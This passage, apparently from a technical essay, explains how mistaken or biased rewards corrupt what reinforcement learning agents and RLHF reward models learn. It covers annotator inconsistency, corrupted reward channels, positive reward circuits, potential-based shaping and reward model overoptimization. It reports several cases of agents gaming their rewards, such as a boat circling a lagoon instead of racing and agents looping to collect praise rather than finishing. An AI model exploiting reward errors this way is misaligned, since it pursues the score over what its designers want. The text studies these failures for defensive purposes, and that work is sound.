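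Repeating questions is a fairly cheap way to expose slips and cases where an annotator has no real opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a task with 10,000 annotations at $0.50 each would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They acknowledge, however, that a person who consistently applies the wrong standard will pass this test. Asking other people can reveal one person's misconception, but when annotators disagree, that alone doesn't show whether someone is mistaken or they want different things.

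Statistical models of unreliable annotators often cover only part of this. Liu and colleagues describe a common extension of the Bradley-Terry formula that multiplies the reward difference between two answers by a number β (beta) for the annotator's reliability. If the better answer's reward is higher by 2, an annotator chooses it 88% of the time with β = 1, 73% with β = 0.5, and 50% with β = 0. Unless β is negative, the annotator is at least as likely to choose the better answer as the worse one, so the model describes random error. A single β per person also can't represent someone who is reliable on some prompts and unreliable on others. Liu and colleagues cite newer models in which reliability varies with the type of prompt.

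### When the observed reward is all the agent has

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, asked what an agent can learn when its reward may be wrong. Reinforcement learning researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving between states and the rewards. Everitt and colleagues add a corruption function C. In each state s, it converts the true reward Ṙ(s), which reflects what the designers want, into the observed reward R̂(s), which the agent receives:

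R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

All rewards lie between 0 and 1. Everitt and colleagues attach them to states instead of actions, which makes little formal difference. In a state where the feedback is accurate, C leaves the reward unchanged. In a state where the agent always receives 1, C turns every true reward into 1. Because C is fixed for each state, an agent gets the same wrong reward every time it visits a state with inaccurate feedback, so C models systematic error. Most reinforcement learning methods already allow for random noise, which is an easier problem because the average of the observed rewards is still correct.

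Everitt and colleagues measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than it would if it knew the true rewards and followed the best policy. Worst-case regret is the agent's largest possible regret across all the situations it might be in.

Their impossibility result has four premises:

- The agent learns about rewards only through the observed rewards.
- Any true reward function is possible.
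- Any corruption function is possible.
- The possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, so each reward r has a mirror image, 1 − r.

It follows that every policy, even a very clever agent's, has at least half the worst-case regret of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each world with its mirror image. Suppose an agent can spend 100 steps in either of two rooms, and it observes a reward of 1 per step in room A and 0 in room B. In one world, these rewards are true. In the mirror world, room A is really worth 0 and room B is worth 1, but the corruption function inverts every reward. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. If it spends all 100 steps in room A, it earns 100 in one world and nothing in the other, so its worst-case regret is 100. If it divides its time equally, it earns 50 in each world, so its worst-case regret is 50. No policy can do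 better, because any policy's true rewards in the two worlds add up to 100.

This worst-case result doesn't make human feedback useless. It depends on allowing for the possibility that the trainer inverts every signal. Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising, since allowing every corruption function removes any connection between true and observed reward. They conclude that designers have to specify how the two are related.

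### Assumptions that make learning possible

An obvious assumption is that only a few states have wrong rewards. Everitt and colleagues assume that some states, the safe ones, certainly have correct rewards and that at most q of the others have wrong ones. They also assume an easy task, in which the agent can reach and stay in any state, and many states have high true rewards. For instance, at least half of the states outside the safe set have a true reward of 0.5 or more.

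Even this is not enough. Everitt and colleagues constructed tasks of this kind in which an agent that maximises observed reward does almost as badly as possible, and so does a more careful agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about true rewards. With ten states outside the safe set, either agent can miss 0.9 of a possible 1 point per step in the long run. After exploring, the careful agent settles on the state that seems best. But the same observations could come from a world with only two corrupt states in which this state is the worst and another is the best. Further visits don't help, because the agent learns about each state's reward only in that state.

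One solution is to let the agent learn about a state's reward from other states. For example, a person in the laboratory might evaluate a situation the robot is not currently in. Everitt and colleagues prove that if at most q states distort what the agent observes, it can learn all the true rewards as long as it can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q states. If q is 2, five observations from different states include at least three correct ones, so a majority vote gives the right answer.

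Comparing observations made from different places works well for faulty sensors, whose errors depend on where the robot is, but less well for human misconceptions. A teacher who doesn't know an arm's joint limits may give the same wrong answer about a position no matter where the arm is, so five observations would repeat one mistake. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that human irrationality and misjudgement probably require different assumptions.

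Another method, quantilisation, does not depend on where the error comes from. Instead of choosing the state with the highest observed reward, the agent picks at random from all states above a threshold. Suppose there are 1,000 states, at most one of them corrupt. Everitt and colleagues' formula sets the threshold at about 0.97. In an easy task, at least 32 states will qualify, so the chance of picking the corrupt one is at most about 3%, and the long-run regret is at most about 0.06 per step. If 10% of the states are corrupt, the limit on regret rises to about 0.53. These limits also assume that an agent can collect high rewards by staying in one state, which is rarely true outside simple problems.

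### Adding a reward the agent can trust

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues escape the impossibility result in a different way, by assuming that the agent also receives a correct environment reward. Their imperfect-feedback Markov decision process contains this reward, R(s, a), and two feedback functions. F\*(s, a) is the correct feedback for taking action a in state s, and F(s, a) is the feedback the person actually gives. A corruption function Γ (gamma) connects them:

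F(s, a) = Γ(F\*(s, a))

The environment reward determines which policy is best, and therefore which feedback is correct. For the robot arm, Γ would leave most feedback unchanged and reverse some of it near the joint limits. Γ must therefore depend on the state and action as well as the feedback value. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues contrast their approach with earlier methods, which assumed that feedback is wrong at random a certain percentage of the time, or that it gets better or worse during training.

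In the two-room example, a trustworthy reward from room A would immediately show which world the agent is in. Real tasks are harder because the trustworthy reward is often sparse. In one of Kessler Faulkner and colleagues' experiments, a robot gets +100 for grasping a cup, −10 for failing and −1 for every other action. This reward shows whether an episode went well but gives little information about any single movement. To find out where the feedback is wrong, the agent has to trace the final result back to individual actions, as their algorithm REPaIR attempts to do.

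RLHF usually has no equivalent of R. The correct judgement F\* may still exist, but the developer can't observe it and so has to estimate indirectly how often annotators are wrong.

### How common errors are

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of wrong labels in five public datasets. It uses Cleanlab, an open-source tool that flags labels that are probably wrong by comparing them with a trained model's predictions. The estimate is the number of flagged samples divided by the total.

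| Dataset | Source of the labels | Samples | Flagged | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language model | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |

The two highest figures would be alarming if they were true error rates. Randomly flipping 38.97% of labels would shrink the average signal to 22% of its true size. Flipping 47.77% would shrink it to about 4%, leaving the labels little better than coin tosses.

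But a flag only means that a label doesn't fit the pattern the model found in the other labels. Pan and colleagues describe the flagged samples as potentially noisy and list subjective standards, fatigue, inattention and lack of expertise among the causes of noise. If most annotators prefer short answers and a few prefer long ones, the tool may flag the minority's honest choices. It may also miss an error that most annotators share, because that error is part of the pattern. The true error rate could therefore be lower or higher than the estimate.

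Pan and colleagues' setup may also raise some of the figures, because it treats each prompt and answer as a separate sample with its own score. HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpful and harmless answers, records which of two answers a person preferred, and SHP infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments. A poor answer can win such a comparison if the alternative is worse. A model that sees only the winning answer might expect a low score, even though the person chose correctly. HelpSteer avoids this problem because its annotators rated each answer from 0 to 4. So the gap between 3.58% and 47.77% doesn't show that HelpSteer's annotators were thirteen times as careful.

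Pan and colleagues also argue that the error rate varies by item, because complex or ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement. A single percentage for a whole dataset can't show whether the errors are spread evenly or concentrated on a few difficult topics.

### How consistent annotators are

Repeated judgements give more direct evidence. Ghafouri and colleagues examined pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated on a scale from 0 to 100. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of pairs in the PRISM dataset, where people rated answers from various language models, and in 35.7% of pairs in PluriHarms, where they rated how harmful prompts were.

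Similar items can differ in ways that justify different ratings, so these figures are not error rates either. In PRISM, however, 44 of the cases involved the same prompt, answer and model. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of them as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as failures of the rating process and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. They based the classification partly on content, so an inconsistent rating of a greeting counted as a non-attitude because a greeting offers little to have an opinion about. The cases show that people do rate inconsistently, but the proportions depend on how the researchers interpreted people's reasons.

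In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators also rated prompts as less harmful than the more consistent half did, by 13.19 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five annotators and taking their majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful. They report that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. In their more detailed account, they give counts: compared with panels drawn from everyone, the label changed for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half took part, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did.

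This shows that the choice of annotators can change the training data considerably, but not that the new labels are better. For this analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied across different prompts on the same theme, such as a type of harm, compared with random groups of that person's ratings. They did not use repeated questions for this measure. Someone who carefully separates mild from serious prompts within a theme could therefore look inconsistent, while someone who rates them all as very harmful would look consistent. That might explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

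The study also found no easy way to identify unreliable annotators in advance. Demographic, political and psychological characteristics explained almost none of the differences in consistency among 97 annotators. Most were somewhat inconsistent, rather than falling into a good group and a bad group, and how inconsistent they were depended on the theme as well as the person.

### Programmed rewards can be wrong too

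Programmed rewards also contain errors. Everitt and colleagues cite an agent that Amodei and Clark trained on a boat-racing game. The agent learned to score highly by circling in a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race. Everitt and colleagues also imagine a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. Knox, Setapen and Stone describe environment reward as flawless by definition, but this is true only if the programmed function is itself the goal. If the designers want the boat to win races, the function can be wrong.

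The corruption function applies to both a faulty program and a mistaken trainer. In either case, an agent that maximises observed reward will tend to seek states where the reward is too high, and more experience will confirm the error.

Human errors arise differently from errors in a programmed reward and are harder to find. A fixed program gives the same reward whenever the same thing happens, so an engineer can reproduce a mistake, find its cause and correct it once. A person's answer may change with the wording of the question, the time of day or what the agent did before. Several people may also disagree without any of them being mistaken, and some may answer without having an opinion.

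People also have an advantage because they can recognise a result nobody planned for. Someone watching the boat would soon notice that it wasn't racing and could punish the circling, even as the score went up. A method that used the score to judge the trainer would classify this correct feedback as an error.

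## How one wrong reward spreads through learned values

A mistaken reward directly changes only one number in a Q-learning agent's table, the estimate for the step the agent has just taken. But the agent also uses that number to update its estimates for earlier steps and to decide where to go next. A mistake in one state can therefore change what the agent does in states where the trainer's feedback was always correct.

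### One mistake in the corridor

Suppose the agent in the five-cell corridor has already learned the true values, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, and receives the trainer's signals on top of the environment reward. In cell 3, a right step is worth 9 and a left step 7.29. The agent tries a left step at random, and the trainer accidentally gives it +6. The update is:

Q(3, left) = 7.29 + 0.5 × (6 + 0.9 × 8.1 − 7.29) = 10.29

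Left now looks better than right in cell 3. The agent, which is now in cell 2, steps right again. The update for this step uses the highest estimate in cell 3, which is the wrong one:

Q(2, right) = 8.1 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 10.29 − 8.1) = 8.68

The estimate for this step is now too high as well, even though the trainer made no mistake about it. Learning one estimate from another is called bootstrapping. It is also how the 10 points at the goal reached the earlier cells.

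The agent corrects this particular mistake after two short detours. It goes left in cell 3 again, gets no reward, and lowers the estimate for going left to 9.05. It comes back, goes left once more, and lowers the estimate to 8.31, which is again below the estimate for going right.

The agent recovers because the inflated estimate keeps leading it back to the step where it can discover the mistake. A wrong punishment keeps the agent from repeating the step that would reveal the mistake. Suppose every estimate is 0 at the start of training and the trainer accidentally gives −1 for the agent's first step right from cell 3. The estimate for that step becomes −0.5. The agent may still reach the goal in this episode and learn that Q(4, right) is 5. But the next time it reaches cell 3, left has an estimate of 0 and right has −0.5, so it turns back. If the trainer gives no more signals, it will turn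 back on every later visit, because nothing it finds in cells 1 to 3 changes either estimate.

Only a random step can now reveal the mistake. If the agent acts at random 10% of the time, it will step right on about one in 20 visits to cell 3. One such step is enough here because it raises Q(3, right) to 2. In a longer corridor with three wrongly punished cells in a row, the agent would get through all three on only about one attempt in 8,000.

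The two mistakes also spread differently. The update uses the highest estimate in the next cell, so an inflated estimate passes back to earlier cells. The wrong punishment stays in cell 3, because the estimate for left is higher and the update uses that one instead. But the 10 points at the goal can't pass back through cell 3 either, so the agent learns nothing in cells 1 and 2 about where the goal is.

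### How far an error reaches

If the value of a state is wrong by e, and the agent's policy leads to that state in k steps, the value of the starting state will eventually be wrong by γᵏ × e. The table shows how much of the error remains.

| Steps before the error | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 5 | 3% | 59% | 95% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 35% | 90% |
| 50 | almost 0% | 0.5% | 61% |

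The first update passes on less than this, because it moves the old estimate only part of the way to its new target. In the example, the highest estimate in cell 3 rose by 1.29, and the estimate for stepping right from cell 2 rose by 0.5 × 0.9 × 1.29 = 0.58. Repeated updates pass on the rest if the error is still there.

An error that the trainer repeats will still be there. Suppose the trainer gives +6 every time the agent steps left in cell 3. The agent can then go back and forth between cells 3 and 2 and collect 6 points on every second step, which is worth

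6 + 0.81 × 6 + 0.81² × 6 + … = 6 / (1 − 0.81) = 31.6

In cell 4, turning back to join this loop is worth 0.9 × 31.6 = 28.4, while stepping into the goal is worth 10. The agent therefore turns back one step from the goal, even though the trainer has never given a wrong signal in that cell.

The repeated reward doesn't have to be this large. Anything above 1.71 makes left the better action in cell 3, and anything above 2.11 makes the agent turn back in cell 4. A one-time accidental reward has to exceed 3.42 to change the agent's choice even briefly.

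### Positive circuits

Values can also go wrong when no reward is a mistake. Suppose a trainer is now the only source of reward in the corridor, and gives +1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for each step back. The episode ends at the goal. Better actions always receive higher rewards, so a TAMER agent, which chooses actions by immediate reward alone, would walk straight to the goal.

An agent that adds up future rewards may not. In cell 4, it can finish and earn 1. Or it can step back, return and repeat this for ever, which earns

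0 + γ + 0 + γ³ + 0 + γ⁵ + … = γ / (1 − γ²)

| Discount factor | Finishing | Going back and forth for ever | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | Finish |
| 0.618 | 1 | 1 | Equal |
| 0.9 | 1 | 4.74 | Avoid the goal |
| 0.99 | 1 | 49.7 | Avoid the goal |

Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. A circuit is a series of steps that returns the agent to where it began, which it can repeat indefinitely. If the rewards around a circuit add up to more than 0 and the discount factor is 1, the total from repeating it eventually exceeds any finite reward at the goal.

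With a discount factor below 1, the trainer could in principle prevent this by giving a larger reward at the goal. At 0.9, that reward would have to be above 4.74. The trainer could also punish each step back, but at 0.9 the punishment would have to be greater than 0.71. Since most trainers give more praise than punishment, they can easily create such a circuit without noticing.

Programmers have made the same mistake. In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but didn't punish it for driving away. The bicycle drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, as Klassen recounts in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016). *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) similarly warns that when language models write reward functions, a bonus the agent can earn at every step may favour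 longer episodes.

### What happened with real trainers

Designers were choosing discount factors that made the problem less severe before anyone had described it for human reward. Knox and Stone collected the values, partly by writing to the researchers. For tasks that end, Thomaz and Breazeal had used 0.75, and Tenorio-Gonzalez and colleagues 0.9. For tasks that go on indefinitely, Isbell and colleagues had used 0.7, Suay and Chernova 0.75, León and colleagues 0.9, and Pilarski and colleagues 0.99. Pilarski's agent acted every 5 milliseconds, so even at 0.99, a reward one second ahead counted for only about 13% of its value.

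To test whether higher discount factors would have caused trouble, Knox and Stone first used their records of the 19 people who had trained TAMER agents in the hill-climbing car task. They fitted a fixed reward model to each person's signals, then had new agents learn from each model for 4,000 episodes, using discount factors from 0 to 1. An episode ended after 400 steps if the car hadn't reached the top of the hill.

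With a discount factor of 1, the car never reached the top in time during the last 500 episodes with any of the 19 models. With 0.99, the same happened for 18 of the 19. Many agents started well at a discount factor of 1 and then quickly got worse. The researchers watched agents trained on five of the models, and all five were driving in circuits. With every model, the agent collected more predicted human reward per episode at a discount factor of 1 than at 0, even though it did worse at the task.

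The 19 people in this experiment had trained agents that looked only at immediate reward, and they might have given different signals to an agent that looked further ahead. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment, in which people trained agents that already used the discount factor being tested.

A simulated robot had to find water in a grid of 30 cells. The shortest route took 19 steps, and the robot took a step about every 0.8 seconds. Participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk pressed one key to give +1 and another to give −1. Like TAMER, the learning algorithm VI-TAMER fitted a reward model to these signals. It then ran about 40 sweeps of value iteration per step, each recalculating the value of every state. The robot therefore almost always followed the best policy for the current reward model, so any failure was due to what it was maximising rather than to slow learning.

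Training stopped when the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps. After excluding unusable sessions, the researchers had between seven and ten trainers for each of five discount factors: 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1. The share of robots that reached the water all five times fell steadily as the discount factor rose. It was significantly lower with a discount factor of 0.9 (p = 0.03) or 1 (p = 0.0006) than with 0. The difference between 0.7 and 0 was not significant, but groups of eight and ten are too small to rule out a real difference.

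The trainers' rewards fit this explanation. In each group, the robots that never reached the water received a higher ratio of positive to negative reward than those that did. Because the grid has a limited number of cells, the researchers could also check each trainer's reward model for circuits. In 35 of the 42 models, at least one circuit had a positive total reward, so a robot that followed the model with a discount factor of 1 would never have gone to the water. Even among the trainers who gave more punishment than praise, half created a positive circuit.

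Some trainers seem to have adapted. All trainers gave mostly positive reward when the discount factor was 0, but most gave mainly negative reward when it was 0.99 or 1. One trainer in the 0.9 group said that the robot hardly responded to praise and only punishment worked. The trainers who avoided positive circuits had all given less than 0.63 points of praise for each point of punishment, which is far from how people usually train.

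### Short-sighted learning as a defence

The simplest defence is a low discount factor, which removes the advantage of going round in circuits and limits how far a mistaken reward can spread. With a discount factor of 0, a wrong reward for a step in cell 3 doesn't affect the value of any earlier step, though a reward model may still apply it to similar states. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, an earlier paper on the same two experiments, Knox and Stone suspected that 0 would generally be best for common tasks that end.

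The drawback, as with TAMER, is that the trainer has to teach every part of the task, and the agent gains nothing by looking for a better route than the one the trainer rewarded. A low discount factor also works better for an agent that learns from human reward than for one that depends on a distant environment reward. In a corridor where the goal is 20 steps away, a discount factor of 0.5 reduces the 10 points at the goal to about 0.00002 at the start, so any signal from the trainer, right or wrong, would outweigh it.

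Knox and Stone tested what short-sighted agents fail to learn, using robots that had learned to reach the water in the experiment described below, where the task doesn't end. They started each robot from each of ten cells off the shortest route. Of the 19 robots with a discount factor of 0.99, 18 reached the water from all ten cells, and robots with lower discount factors did so less often. When the researchers then blocked the shortest route near the water, nine of the 19 found another way, compared with one of 14 robots with a discount factor of 0.9 and none with lower values. These results suggest that the far-sighted robots had learned where the water was, not just a series of steps. But the robots may also have had different amounts of experience in the ten starting cells, which makes the first comparison less certain.

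### Removing the ending

An agent avoids the goal in the corridor because reaching it ends the episode and stops the praise. One remedy is to treat the task as continuing, so that when the agent reaches the goal, it returns immediately to the start and keeps accumulating rewards.

When the trainer gives +1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for each step back, an agent that always goes right earns 1 on every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, that is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, while going back and forth near the goal is still worth 4.74. The best policy is therefore to head for the goal again and again.

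If a generous trainer adds the same bonus c to every reward in a continuing task, the value of every policy rises by c / (1 − γ), so the ranking of policies stays the same. In a task that ends, longer episodes include the bonus more times, so the ranking can change.

This remedy removes the penalty for finishing, but it doesn't correct a reward that is wrong for the task. Suppose again that the agent also receives the environment reward and the trainer always gives +6 for a left step in cell 3. In the continuing corridor, going to the goal repeatedly is worth 26.2 from cell 3, but the loop between cells 3 and 2 is still worth 31.6. A large enough systematic error can therefore still make a loop the best choice.

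Knox and Stone repeated the grid experiment as a continuing task, with 20 to 23 usable trainers for each discount factor. Success rates were now generally high at all discount factors below 1, with no significant differences between them. The share of robots that reached the water all five times was highest at 0.99. Robots did somewhat worse at a discount factor of 1, but designers rarely use that value for tasks that never end. More praise was no longer associated with failure, and for discount factors up to 0.9, the more successful robots had received more positive reward.

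According to Knox and Stone, this was the first time live human reward had successfully trained an agent that looked far ahead. They compare the two versions of the task with some caution, because they ran the experiments at different times and probably with different groups of people.

### When updates favour nearby states

VI-TAMER can recalculate the value of every state because the grid has only 30 cells. Larger tasks have far too many states for this. Most algorithms, including Q-learning, mainly update states that the agent visits or could soon reach, a tendency Knox and Stone call local bias.

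To test its effect, they built a version that ran simulated walks of 40 steps from the robot's current cell and updated only the values along those walks. The discount factor was 0.99 and the task was continuing, so the positive circuits problem should have been gone. Yet the robots took much longer to find the water:

| Updates | Trainers | Median steps to the water for the first time | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
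| All states | 22 | 70 | 93 |
| Mostly nearby states | 19 | 250 | 272 |

The likely reason is that all values start at 0. As the trainer gives praise, the values of nearby cells rise while those of distant cells stay at 0. The robot then prefers the part of the grid it has already visited, and returning there raises those values further. The trainer can't correct this by praising steps near the water, because the robot never goes there.

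Starting with high values everywhere would encourage the robot to explore, but Knox and Stone expected this to frustrate trainers, because the robot would seem to ignore them. They suggested starting with moderately high values, or with an estimate of the average reward, but tested neither.

Treating the task as continuing still seemed to give a smaller benefit. Among robots with local bias that had completed the route in the fewest possible steps, about 37% later relapsed into worse behaviour in the continuing version, compared with 78% in the version that ended. The groups had only 11 and nine robots, and the difference was not quite statistically significant. The continuing version also helped in the car task, where the agent's algorithm had a local bias too. With a discount factor of 0.99, the car reached the top an average of 153 steps sooner than in the version that ended, but it still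 did much worse than with a low discount factor.

In the last experiment, Knox and Stone put a pit closer to the start than the water, so trainers could no longer succeed by punishing every step. That method works when a task can end only at the goal, because a far-sighted robot learns to finish as soon as possible, but here the robot would jump into the pit. Full updates in the continuing task again gave the best results, but in the version that ended, more robots succeeded with local bias than with full updates. Knox and Stone suspect that local bias, the weaker algorithm, was less likely to find the positive circuits. If the trainer's rewards favour the wrong behaviour, an agent that is worse at maximising them may do the task better.

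Knox and Stone recommend short-sighted learning for practical uses, where local bias is hard to avoid, and continuing tasks for research on agents that look further ahead. They base both recommendations on two small tasks and one kind of interface, and they say that different instructions or keys could change the results.

### When extra reward is safe

If the agent has a trustworthy environment reward too, the designer can also restrict the form of the extra reward so that it can't change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out this form in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*.

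The designer first gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which usually estimates how good the state is. For a step from state s to state s′, the extra reward is then

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent receives the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added.

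The proof follows from adding up the extra rewards along any path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, as does every later term, so only −Φ(s₀) is left. The action value with the extra reward is therefore Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, the order of the actions doesn't change, and the optimal policy stays optimal. Klassen points out that the values of any other policy shift in the same way, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal.

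In the corridor, the potential could be minus the number of steps to the goal, which is −4 in cell 1, −1 in cell 4 and 0 in cell 5. With γ = 0.9, a step from cell 3 to cell 4 earns 0.9 × (−1) − (−2) = 1.1, and the step back earns −0.8. The table compares these extra rewards with the signals of the trainer who gives +1 for steps towards the goal and 0 for steps back.

| In cell 4 | Potential-based reward | Trainer's reward |
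|---|---|---|
| Step into the goal | +1 | +1 |
| Step back to cell 3 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Step from cell 3 to cell 4 | +1.1 | +1 |
| Total for finishing | 1 | 1 |
| Total for going back and forth for ever | 1 | 4.74 |

The potential-based reward gives the agent the same total whether it finishes or goes back and forth forever, so the agent's choice depends only on the 10 points from the environment. With the trainer's reward, going back and forth has an advantage of 3.74 over finishing. The 10 points outweigh this advantage, but with a discount factor of 0.99 it would be 48.7 and the agent would avoid the goal.

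*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds however wrong the potential is, and even if it changes during training, as long as it is 0 in every state where an episode ends. Otherwise, the leftover potential would act as a bonus for ending there. A systematic mistake, such as giving the highest potentials to the cells farthest from the goal, would slow learning, perhaps badly, but wouldn't change the best policy.

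Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the task. Some such rewards leave it unchanged, though. In the corridor, the best policy stays the same with a repeated reward of up to 1.71 for left steps in cell 3. But a designer can't know that limit without knowing the true values, which the agent is trying to learn.

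### Why human feedback doesn't fit the formula

A trainer giving potential-based reward by hand would have to take back later exactly what they had given earlier, after allowing for the discount factor. In the corridor, praise of 1.1 for entering cell 4 requires a punishment of 0.8 for going back. A trainer who gives more praise than punishment, or who sometimes misses a step, breaks this balance. Potentials may change over time, but a trainer whose praise fades as the agent improves does not take back the earlier praise.

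Feedback often concerns the action as well as the state it leads to. Wiewiora and colleagues later extended the method to give each pair of state and action its own potential, Φ(s, a). The extra reward then totals −Φ(s, a), which differs between actions, so the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back when it chooses an action. Without this correction, the extra reward can change its choice.

The advice people naturally give usually has the wrong form. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) point out that it may be difficult or impossible for a person to express advice as a potential. They describe a 20-by-20 grid where the agent must get from the top left corner to the bottom right. The advice is +1 for every step right or down and 0 for any other step. The advice is sensible, but a step right followed by a step back left earns a total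 of 1, so it contains the same positive circuit as the trainer's rewards in the corridor.

Researchers have tried to automate the conversion. In *Shaping Mario with Human Advice*, Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues demonstrated a potential-based framework that let people advise a *Mario*-playing agent while it learned. Behboudian and colleagues examined a 2015 method called dynamic potential-based advice, which accepts any advice expressed as rewards. The agent learns a second table, Φ(s, a), from the negated advice rewards. It then adds γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) to the environment reward. The method's inventors had claimed that starting the table at 0 was enough to keep the best policy unchanged.

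Behboudian and colleagues showed that the claim is wrong. Once the second table has settled, its entries satisfy

Φ(s, a) = −advice + γΦ(s′, a′)

Rearranging this gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = advice. The agent again receives the original advice as extra reward, so bad advice can change which policy is best. The proof wrongly used the table's starting values of 0 for the total left over, which depends on the table's current values. The original experiments missed the problem because they didn't test whether advice could lead the agent to a worse policy.

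The method is safe if the agent adds the current Φ(s, a) back to its action values before choosing an action. But this removes the advice's effect on the agent's choices, and in Behboudian and colleagues' experiments, good advice no longer sped up learning. They stopped converting the advice and instead reduced its influence to zero over the course of training.

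## How labelling errors pass through a reward model into behaviour

A Q-learning agent passes an error from one estimate to the next. In RLHF, a labelling error spreads through the reward model, which applies what it learned from one label to other prompts and answers. Training then moves the policy towards the answers the reward model scores highest, which it tends to overrate.

### From one label to many answers

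A reward model for text is usually a language model with a new final layer. In a simple version described by Liu and colleagues, the language model turns a prompt and an answer into a list of features (4,096 for LLaMA 7B), and the reward is a weighted sum of these features. All prompts share the same weights, so a label that changes a feature's weight also changes the predicted reward of every other answer with that feature.

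Suppose there are only two features: whether the answer is correct (1 or 0) and its length in hundreds of words. Their weights are 1 and 0, so the model ignores length. An annotator compares a correct answer of 100 words with a wrong one of 300 words and carelessly picks the wrong one. One step of fitting changes the weights by

α × (1 − P) × (features of the preferred answer − features of the other answer)

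where P is the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. Here P is 27%. With α = 0.5, the weight for correctness falls to 0.63 and the weight for length rises to 0.73. On a different prompt, a wrong answer of 300 words now scores 2.19 and a correct answer of 200 words scores 2.10. The model has the wrong preference in a comparison that nobody made.

Real learning rates are much smaller, so a single slip has little effect among thousands of correct labels. A repeated mistake is different. Pan and colleagues show that if a label is wrong with probability ρ, the expected training loss is

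(1 − ρ) × loss against the correct label + ρ × loss against wrong labels

If annotators misjudge one type of prompt 70% of the time, the wrong labels get 70% of the weight for that type, no matter how accurate the annotators are on other types. Pan and colleagues warn that reward models tend to memorise wrong labels instead of learning the preference behind the correct ones.

Annotators' random errors can also become systematic errors in the policy's reward. Once developers stop training the reward model, it gives the same score to the same answer every time. If a few chance mistakes have raised the score of some kind of answer, the policy will receive that inflated score whenever it produces such an answer.

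### Choosing the highest score

Suppose a language model writes five answers, each worth 5, and the reward model scores them 4.3, 5.6, 4.8, 6.2 and 4.1. The scores average 5, so the reward model is right on average. But a developer who picks the answer with the highest score gets one that the reward model overrates by 1.2.

Best-of-n sampling is a common technique that picks the highest-scoring of n answers. The larger n is, the more the winner's score overstates its quality. The second column of the table assumes equally good answers and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The third column assumes that one answer in 1,000 has a serious flaw, such as a convincing but invented source, that the reward model scores as excellent.

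| Answers to choose from | Average overestimate of the chosen answer | Chance that at least one answer has the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 63% |

The overestimate does no harm in itself, because the chosen answer is as good as the others. The harm comes from the rare flaw, since the reward model will choose a flawed answer whenever there is one.

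If the answers differ in quality, part of the improvement in the score is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the case in which quality and error are independent and normally distributed:

real share of the improvement = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the errors and quality have equal variance, half of the improvement is real. If the errors have half the standard deviation of quality, 80% is real. The share is never negative, so this kind of noise can slow progress but can't make the answers worse.

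Answers get worse only if the reward model's errors are larger for the kinds of answers that training favours. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the labelled data, the reward model may learn to reward length without limit. The policy then writes longer and longer answers, well beyond the lengths that people judged.

### The rise and fall of true reward

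To measure this effect, Gao and colleagues needed far more labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they replaced the annotators with a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They treated its score as the true reward and called it the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning.

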